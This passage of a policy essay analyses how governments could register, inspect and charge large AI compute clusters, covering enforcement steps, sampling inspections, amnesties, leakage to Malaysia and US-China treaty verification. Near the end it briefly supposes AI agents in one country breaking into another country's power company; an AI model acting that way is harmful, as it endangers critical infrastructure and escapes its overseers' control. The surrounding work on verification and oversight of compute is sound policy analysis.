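A cryptocurrency mine that converts to AI can also let its registration lapse, because the law covers only mining, so it would leave the register just when an AI authority became interested in it. Vistra had argued that the law required a broader register of large flexible loads, but the commission disagreed. Less than two years later, state planners wanted to ask data centres about their water use but had no complete list of operators to contact (Martin, 2026, *There's No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators*). An AI cluster register should therefore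 cover any site with enough suitable chips, whatever its owner says they are for.

### From a letter to a suspension

Most suspected sites will turn out to be innocent, as in the earlier search example. The authority should therefore start with the simplest step, asking questions, and use stronger powers only when the answers don't match the records.

| Step | Power needed | Likely error | How an innocent owner clears itself |
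|---|---|---|---|
| Query | none to ask, a statute to punish silence | writing to the landlord instead of the chip owner | describe the equipment and attach an invoice |
| Order to file | authority to decide who is covered | counting separate sites as one | file under protest, then appeal |
| Records demand | subpoena | asking for customers' secrets | ask a judge to narrow it |
| Inspection | consent, a warrant or a right of entry | missing a second hall, or miscounting | have its own staff count alongside |
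| Fine | a hearing or a lawsuit | punishing an honest mistake | appeal and recover the money with interest |
| Suspension | an explicit power or a court order | stopping lawful work | get a fast hearing where the authority must prove its case |

A query works better if the authority can punish companies that do not answer. The Texas commission, for example, can fine companies that do not answer its staff in time. A Bitcoin mine that received a query could send the purchase invoice for its machines, and the authority could close the case in writing. It should keep that record so that it does not query the mine again next year over the same power bill.

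An order to file is harder when the facts are clear but the law is unclear. An owner that disputes whether two of its sites count as linked could register both without admitting that it had to. The authority would get the information, and the owner would avoid daily fines while a tribunal decided.

American constitutional law limits how an authority could demand records and inspect sites. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that let police inspect hotels' guest records on demand, because hotels could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court required workplace safety inspectors to get a warrant if an owner refused entry. But a judge can grant such a warrant based on a neutral inspection plan, without evidence against that particular site. A cluster authority could therefore publish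 a plan to visit, say, a quarter of all large data centres each year.

#### Counting chips and accounting for hours

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspections in which officials count chips and install cameras to make sure declared chips stay on site. Governments could start such inspections immediately if they had access, whereas many technical methods need years of research. The paper is about treaties, but Scher and Thiergart think much of their approach would also work for domestic rules.

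Inspectors don't need to count every chip. A site with 150,000 chips, at eight per server, has 18,750 servers. If inspectors pick 60 at random and look up their serial numbers in the filing, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one undeclared server when 5% of the servers are undeclared:

chance of finding one = 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

This works only if inspectors can choose from the whole building. An owner that hides a locked hall will pass inspection, so inspectors should also compare the count with the site's power supply and floor plan.

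An inspector cannot tell from counting chips whether the owner carried out a large training run without reporting it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre could log what its chips did, to show that too few chip-hours are unexplained for a forbidden run to have taken place. Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s can prove how it used 80% of its chip-hours in a year. Running at 40% of peak speed, the chips could complete about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in the remaining hours. That would rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations at that site, but not a run above the EU's threshold or one spread over several sites. The log is also hard to check, because an inspector may need to rerun some of the work on computers that both sides trust.

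#### Stopping the work

New York's financial regulator can impose fines for filing violations after a hearing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal Attorney General or a participating state attorney general would have to sue for a penalty. A lawsuit takes longer, but it gives a wrongly accused company an independent judge from the start.

The same bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or use of a frontier model, but only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so failing to register would not be enough. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this in an emergency. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. If the developer applied for a hearing within ten days, the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and reach a decision, and would have to justify the order. Violating an order could bring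 a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

Thirty days of idle time on 150,000 H100s would cost $216 million, and the bill offers no compensation for a mistaken order. The loss might be smaller because an order covers a model, not a building, and the owner could use the chips for other work. Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary made it final, except on constitutional claims.

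An injunction would be the better remedy against a company that refused to register. The bill bars large developers from operating a frontier model without a current statement, so a court could order the company to stop operating the model until it filed. An honest company could end the order in a day by sending in the form.

### No registration number, no power

The authority has to find an owner before it can fine them. If suppliers must refuse to deal with any owner who lacks a registration number, owners have to come forward themselves to get access.

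| Condition | Who does the checking | Who can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | utilities | sites with their own generators, sites already connected |
| Chip purchase | chip and server makers | buyers of used or smuggled chips, companies that design their own |
| Cloud contract | cloud companies | customers that split orders, developers with their own clusters |
| Insurance | insurers | companies rich enough to cover their own losses |
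| Tax relief | tax offices | owners in places that offer no relief |

Texas is testing disclosure as a condition of connecting to the grid. *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals* (Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 2026) reports that on 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in ERCOT's connection process before any more could move forward. He warned that the state could refuse to connect projects that did not disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community, according to POWER's *Public Utility Commission of Texas*. For a company waiting to switch on a $5 billion site, being refused a connection is a far greater threat than a penalty of $25,000 a day.

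It also shows the drawback of acting late, because developers that had already planned their projects had to wait for the audit, whatever they had disclosed. The legal basis matters too, so a legislature that wants utilities to refuse unregistered clusters should say so in the statute. In July the commission unanimously adopted grid standards for data centres, meant to prevent cascading outages (Webb 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). Yet later that month the state's energy agencies asked for more authority over data centres (Weber 2026, *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers*).

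The condition should probably apply to chip sales. A few manufacturers supply most of the market, and a site that generates its own electricity still needs chips. The burden would be larger for resellers, who would have to check each buyer and pass the number on. Applying the condition to cloud contracts would cover developers that own no chips, but the provider would have to turn away a paying customer.

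Making registration a condition of insurance would mostly affect companies that borrow, because lenders usually insist on insurance. Making it a condition of tax relief would affect even the largest technology groups, which could do without insurance. The newcomer would register to keep New York's sales tax exemption, worth about $180 million to it, even if it had no chance of being caught unregistered. But the state will lose this option for its largest sites if the governor succeeds in ending their exemption.

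The authority should show the owner's declared capacity alongside each registration number. Otherwise a company could register 10,000 chips and use the number to buy 100,000. Suppliers would report each sale or connection under that number, and the authority would add them up. It should also issue numbers automatically when a filing is complete, so that registration does not become a licence. Some false filings would get through, but the authority could investigate them later, when it would at least know the site's address.

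### Rewards for insiders

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, because insiders can confirm or contradict many kinds of claims and both methods have worked in other fields. If inspectors speak privately to 30 employees at every site, it is also harder to identify the one who reveals something.

Many potential witnesses have little protection. California's law on frontier AI protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It would not cover an electrician who wires an undeclared data hall or a driver who delivers the servers. The rules for a cluster register should protect anyone who works at a site or supplies it, including contractors, and should cancel confidentiality agreements that would stop them from talking to the authority.

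The FRONTIER Act would set up a confidential channel for the public to report safety incidents, but it would offer no rewards for reporting. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer, but could ignore those from the public.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people 10% to 30% of the money collected when their tips lead to sanctions above $1 million. A year of New York's filing fines would total $365,000, below that minimum. Without the minimum, the reward would be $36,500 to $109,500, which is not much for an engineer who might never work in the industry again. But 30% of a $365 million fine would be about $110 million. A reward that large could tempt employees to wait while the fine grew, so the authority should cap rewards and pay less to people who delay.

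Rewards will also attract mistaken and malicious tips. Paying only after the authority collects a fine discourages some of them, but officials should be especially careful with tips from people who work for a competitor of the accused company.

### Giving late filers a way back

Some owners will miss the first deadline because they misread the rule, and others will hide their clusters on purpose and later regret it. Both groups may stay unregistered if coming forward brings the full penalty. An amnesty would let them register and pay the charge they owe, with interest but without a fine. Waiving the charge as well would be unfair to companies that paid on time.

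The penalty has to be high enough to make the offer attractive. At 8% interest, the newcomer would pay $32.6 million to come forward a year late. If the authority collected 2.2 times the charge from owners it caught, staying hidden for another year would cost about $30 million on average, so an owner who cared only about money would wait. At three times the charge, the average cost would be about $42 million, and the same owner would do better to file.

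The US tax authority's programme for undeclared foreign accounts worked partly because staying hidden had become riskier. It began in 2009, as the Swiss bank UBS was handing over the names of American customers. By the time it closed in 2018, more than 56,000 taxpayers had paid $11.1 billion in tax, interest and penalties. The main penalty rose from 20% of the highest account balance in the first round to 27.5% in a later one, which made waiting for the next offer less attractive. An AI authority could open its amnesty just before it first compared the register with chip makers' sales records, and charge more under any later amnesty.

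The amnesty should not cover owners that the authority has already contacted, because owners would then wait to be contacted before coming forward. It also should not protect a company from punishment for other offences, such as smuggling the chips.

### How many inspectors

A national register of very large clusters would need a small but specialised staff. Suppose it lists 40 sites, and a team of three spends five days on each one every year, including preparation and the report. That takes 600 working days. Writing to the 218 suspected sites in the earlier example, at one day each, takes 218 days. Visiting the 20 that a second source also flagged, at 15 days each, takes 300 days, and checking 100 tips, at two days each, takes 200 days. The total is 1,318 days. If each inspector works 200 days a year, the authority needs seven inspectors.

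If every visit took twice as long, the authority would need eleven inspectors. It would also need analysts to run the searches, lawyers to obtain warrants and argue cases, and managers, perhaps 20 people in all. At $200,000 each, they would cost $4 million a year, less than one per cent of a $500 million safety budget. With a threshold of 16 H100s, there could be thousands of sites to visit, and a staff of that size could inspect only a small sample.

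## Clusters outside the regulator's territory

A national inspector has no right to enter a data centre in another country. Leakage, the movement of an activity to a place where the rule does not apply, can therefore undermine a compute register. A company can build its next cluster where there is no register or charge, or it can stay at home and rent chips abroad. Renting is quicker, because a very large site takes at least a year to build.

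Leakage also raises the bill for companies that stay, as any gap in the register does. If a fifth of the 2.5 million registered H100-equivalents in the earlier example moved abroad, the rate needed to collect $500 million would rise from $200 to $250 per H100-equivalent, giving the remaining companies slightly more reason to leave.

### What holds clusters in place

A large cluster needs a grid with a few hundred megawatts to spare, and few places have one. Malaysia is attractive partly because it has secured electricity for 12.3 gigawatts of planned data centres, according to The Business Times. Epoch AI's figures for Meta's site imply 1,135 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, if cooling took a fifth of Malaysia's 12.3 gigawatts and AI computing equipment used the rest, the country could power about 11 million H100-equivalents, nearly three-quarters of the world's stock in late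 2025. But much of the power will go to ordinary cloud computing instead.

Export licence requirements limit where companies can move their clusters, but the US requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. The companies that an American register would most need to cover can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than their foreign rivals.

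Training doesn't need to stay as close to customers and staff as inference does. A service that has to respond quickly works best near its users, and some customers must keep their data in their own country. A training run can take place almost anywhere, and its engineers can work remotely if a local team maintains the machines.

In the clearest case of leakage so far, Chinese companies reportedly leased computing power in South-east Asia after the US stopped them from importing advanced chips in 2022, as The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) describes. Analysts quoted by The Business Times also expect Malaysia to benefit if American cloud companies move projects abroad because of restrictions on building at home. Both examples involve restrictions, so neither shows that a company would move to avoid a small fee.

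### How large a charge would matter

At $200 per H100, the example company, which has 150,000 chips and draws 200 megawatts, would pay $30 million a year. Other differences between locations can easily be worth more than that.

| Difference between two locations | Value to the company |
|---|---|
| Safety charge of $200 per H100 | $30m a year |
| Electricity cheaper by 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $17.5m a year |
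| Electricity cheaper by 14 cents, roughly the gap between industrial prices in California and Texas | $245m a year |
| Exemption from a 4% sales tax on the chips | $180m once, or $36m a year over five years |
| Opening five days sooner | $36m once |

The charge is equivalent to an electricity price difference of 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. A company choosing between two otherwise identical sites might care about that, but sites are rarely so similar. Governments also compete for data centres with subsidies that can be much larger than the charge. India's 2026 budget, for example, offered foreign cloud companies that use Indian data centres a tax holiday until 2047.

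Suppose that building abroad would cost the company an extra $50 million a year in transport, staff and financing. Leaving would then save money only if the charge exceeded $333 per H100 a year. At $2,000 per H100, or 11% of the rent, the company would owe $300 million a year and would have a strong reason to leave. A modest safety charge is therefore unlikely to cause much leakage by itself. Gaining secrecy, or avoiding strict safety duties or a long wait for permission, could be worth far more to a developer than avoiding the charge.

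### Malaysia's planned register

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced the country's disclosure plan at a ministry event on 12 November 2026. Reuters reported that Malaysia was considering a law, while the state news agency, Bernama, said it would write the requirement into law, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The Digital Ministry expects to put a bill to Parliament in 2027, so the duty is not yet in force.

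Operators would report how many AI chips they import, how much power they use, where their sites are and who their largest cloud customers are. Malaysia's government wants to track each site throughout its life, not just when it approves the project. But Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that Johari has not said whether operators would have to give chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites.

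Without those details, officials would struggle to check the numbers. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and Nvidia's newer B200 at 1,000. Ignoring the rest of the servers, 70 megawatts could therefore supply 100,000 H100s or 70,000 B200s. If a B200 is two and a half times as fast as an H100, the B200 site has 75% more computing power for the same electricity.

Johari told The Star, in a written reply carried by The Straits Times, that the plan covers only chips subject to US export controls. That makes sense for catching smugglers, but a cluster of Chinese-designed chips could stay out of the register however large it was. If Washington stopped controlling an older chip, Malaysian operators would stop declaring it. A safety register would therefore need its own threshold.

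Malaysia also plans to bill operators for electricity they reserve but don't use. An operator that reserved 100 megawatts and used 50 would pay for all 100. This would make it expensive to keep a half-empty data hall to hide the fact that chips have left the country.

A host government may hesitate to use these powers because data centres bring in investment. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. On 12 November Johari said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's local affiliate. Six days later CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reported that an investigation was under way. After Washington blacklisted the company, the ministry arranged for operators to be told not to host it. American pressure probably explains much of the change, and Malaysia might act more slowly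 on a safety concern that Washington did not share.

### China, the Gulf and India

China requires companies to file many public generative AI services with its internet regulator, but the requirement doesn't cover clusters. In 2025, China's industry ministry published a plan to give computing resources common identifiers so customers could find spare capacity across the country. The system is meant to create a market, but officials could later turn it into a register.

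The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia get their most advanced chips under US licences, so American officials may know more about Gulf clusters than the public there does. A 2025 Saudi draft law would let foreign law govern some data centres in Saudi Arabia. If it passed, another country might be able to apply its registration rules to those data centres with Saudi consent.

Since 2022, India has required data centres and cloud providers to keep customers' names, addresses and ownership details for five years. These records could help with customer checks, but they do not include chip counts. None of these governments appears to require every owner of a large AI cluster to declare its chips.

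### Ways to reach a cluster abroad

| Option | Clusters it reaches | Clusters it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for parent companies | foreign sites of domestic groups | foreign groups' sites |
| Market access rule | those used to train models sold at home | those used only for internal work or other markets |
| Export licence | those that need new controlled chips | those already full, or using other chips |
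| Mutual recognition | those in partner countries | those everywhere else |
| Charge on imported AI services | those behind paid services sold at home | those behind free or internal services |
| Treaty | declared sites in member states | hidden sites and non-members |

A registration rule that applies to parent companies would probably cover the most capacity soonest. Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, so the US could register most of it by requiring American corporate groups to declare their clusters worldwide.

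The same rule could prevent most relocation to avoid the charge. The home country would give credit for any similar charge that the host collected:

payment to the home country = (home rate − host rate) × capacity abroad

If the US charged $200 per H100 and Malaysia charged $120, an American group with 150,000 H100s in Malaysia would pay $18 million there and $12 million at home, the same $30 million total as for a domestic site. Malaysia would also have a reason to raise its rate to $200, since the group would otherwise pay the difference to the US. More than 50 countries have adopted a minimum tax on multinational companies that works similarly. A group could still escape by moving its headquarters, but that would be a drastic step to avoid a charge of this size.

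A regulator can reach foreign developers by setting conditions on sales in its market. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based, and developers outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there. The EU could also ask where a model was trained and whether that site was on a recognised register. This approach works when the market is too large for developers to abandon. Even the EU's leverage is limited, as Meta withheld some of its models there in 2024, citing unclear rules.

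An exporting country could make chip licences conditional on registration. A cluster that cannot get new chips soon falls behind. If the largest training runs keep doubling in size every six months, a cluster that can handle today's largest run could handle only a sixteenth of the largest run two years from now. But this leverage will shrink as China makes better chips, or if Washington relaxes its export controls. President Trump suggested in November that the US might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

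Under mutual recognition, each country would accept filings made in the other. The two registers would need the same units and compatible thresholds, and officials would have to trust each other's inspections. Malaysia has taken a step toward this by offering to confirm details of particular sites when US authorities ask, but the US has no domestic cluster register to offer in return.

A charge on imported AI services would resemble the EU's carbon charge on imported steel. If computing made up half the price of a service, the $200 charge would add about 0.6% to that price, raising roughly $6 million on $1 billion of imports. But customs officials cannot see how much computing went into an answer, and the developer's own figures would be hard to check. Washington has also threatened tariffs against countries that tax American digital services, and the revenue hardly seems worth the risk of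 tariffs.

### A treaty that covers clusters above 16 H100s

The most detailed treaty proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far more capable than humans would probably lead to human extinction. They estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

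Besides registering clusters, the agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit the example cluster would pass in less than five hours. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, inspectors from both the US and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing.

Each state would move all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites and submit a register of them within 120 days. The register would list location, chip type and quantity, serial numbers where available, and network connections, and states would update it at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, states would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were.

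Smaller clusters would take longer to find. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest over two years. This schedule conflicts with the 120-day deadline in the agreement's text. The first-day target assumes governments have already found the largest sites.

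Algorithmic progress creates a harder problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. To give the same protection, a threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient, though they acknowledge that such bans are usually a bad idea. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away, or that developers can make it safe in time, will think the ban's harms outweigh its benefits.

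States could agree to a register without accepting the other measures, including the ban. In a staged version, the US and China would first exchange confidential yearly lists of important AI systems, with the hardware they use and the location and capacity of data centres. They would also notify each other before very large training runs.

### Six ways to check another state's declarations

A treaty partner would need some way to check such declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into checking four claims: the declared work took place as described, it followed the rules, the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and no large clusters are hidden. A register helps most with the last claim, because inspectors can compare the register with chip sales and the sites they find.

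The proposal covers thousands of high-end chips running for several months, so it would exclude most of the small clusters that Scher and colleagues want to monitor. It describes six "layers" of verification, each meant to check all four claims.

| Layer | How it works | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | chips sign records of the work they do | secure designs that chipmakers adopt, and perhaps new chips |
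| Network taps | devices sample the data passing between chips | taps that both sides trust, and secure computers to analyse the samples |
| Analog sensors | readings such as power use reveal undeclared work | sensors, sealed server cases and tests for faked records |
| Whistleblower programmes | staff report violations | safe channels and legal protection |
| Interviews | inspectors compare employees' accounts | an agreed right to question staff |
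| National intelligence | agencies look for hidden sites and false claims | little that large states lack |

The three layers that rely on people could start soon. The other three are not ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent them until researchers make substantial progress. Drawing on an earlier study, Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring inside chips to take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might take months. They think retrofitting existing chips could take another one to two years if authorities already know where the chips are, which makes three to seven years in total.

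If retrofitting fails, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, according to Baker and colleagues. Network taps and sensors are attractive because owners could add some versions to the chips they already have.

Combining layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the three human layers has a 50% chance of exposing a violation. If those chances are independent, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one layer will expose it. But a government that picks only loyal staff for a secret cluster weakens all three at once, and the combined chance could be much closer to 50%. This is a good reason to fund the technical layers now, even though no treaty requires them.

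### Who would pay for a treaty body

States already share the cost of checking compliance with nuclear agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year in the mid-2020s and spent more than a third of it on verification. The CTBTO, which prepares for the nuclear test-ban treaty, ran a worldwide network of monitoring stations on about $130 million a year.

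Both bodies start from the United Nations scale of contributions. It depends mainly on national income, with discounts for poor and indebted countries, a minimum of 0.001% and a maximum of 22%. A body with fewer members scales up the rates:

a member's share = its UN rate ÷ the sum of all members' UN rates

The IAEA also excuses poorer members from paying part of the cost of inspections, which helps explain why the US pays about a quarter of the agency's budget.

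A state can lose its vote at the IAEA if it owes as much as its dues for the previous two years, and at the CTBTO if a bill goes unpaid for a year. The penalty does little to stop states from paying late within those limits. The US has for decades paid its IAEA dues late in the year, leaving the agency short of cash for months.

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, only members of the Executive Council would pay, initially the US and China. The two countries would have to agree on the budget and how to divide it. If they divided a budget of $200 million a year in proportion to their UN rates for 2025 to 2027 (22% for the US and about 20% for China), the US would pay about $105 million and China $95 million. If they divided it by their shares of the world's computing power (71% for the US and about 9% for China), the US would pay about $178 million and China $22 million.

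China would prefer the second formula, but American negotiators could fairly reply that verification benefits both sides equally. Splitting the cost by capacity also rewards a state for hiding chips, because each undeclared cluster lowers its bill. National income is a safer basis for the charges in a treaty whose main purpose is to get honest declarations.

### Military and state-owned clusters

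Governments usually exempt their own most sensitive work. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and New York's law covers only nongovernmental developers. A domestic safety charge can still work with such exemptions, but a military exemption in a treaty could hide the cluster the other side fears most.

Exempting military clusters also makes civilian evasion harder to find. Suppose chipmakers have sold 5 million H100-equivalents in a country and its civilian register lists 4.6 million. The other 400,000 could be in military sites, storage, scrapyards or hidden commercial clusters. If the defence ministry confidentially declared a total of 300,000, without revealing any addresses, officials would have only 100,000 left to explain.

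Scher and colleagues would keep military clusters in the treaty but inspect them with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors than at other clusters. They acknowledge that other states might find this unfair. The US and the Soviet Union set some precedent for openness between rivals when they confidentially exchanged the coordinates of strategic weapons sites under the START I treaty of 1991.

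State-owned companies that sell computing power are easier to deal with. China's state telecom companies and the AI companies backed by Gulf governments compete with private providers, so they should register and pay on the same terms. Contracts for chips or market access should require this explicitly, because a government may otherwise claim immunity in a foreign court.

### Where the US-China dialogue stood in late 2026

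ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. Before their next meeting, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked how the text would define an "incident" and who would answer at each end.

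Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump said that week that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

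Neither government appears to have proposed that the two countries declare clusters to each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. But registers could make the incident channel more useful. If AI agents running in one country broke into a power company in the other, officials would need to quickly find the cluster running them and reach someone who could shut it down. Each government could search its own register when the other called, without handing over the list.

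A full treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. The president could probably agree to a limited exchange of information on his own authority, but a later president could end it just as easily.
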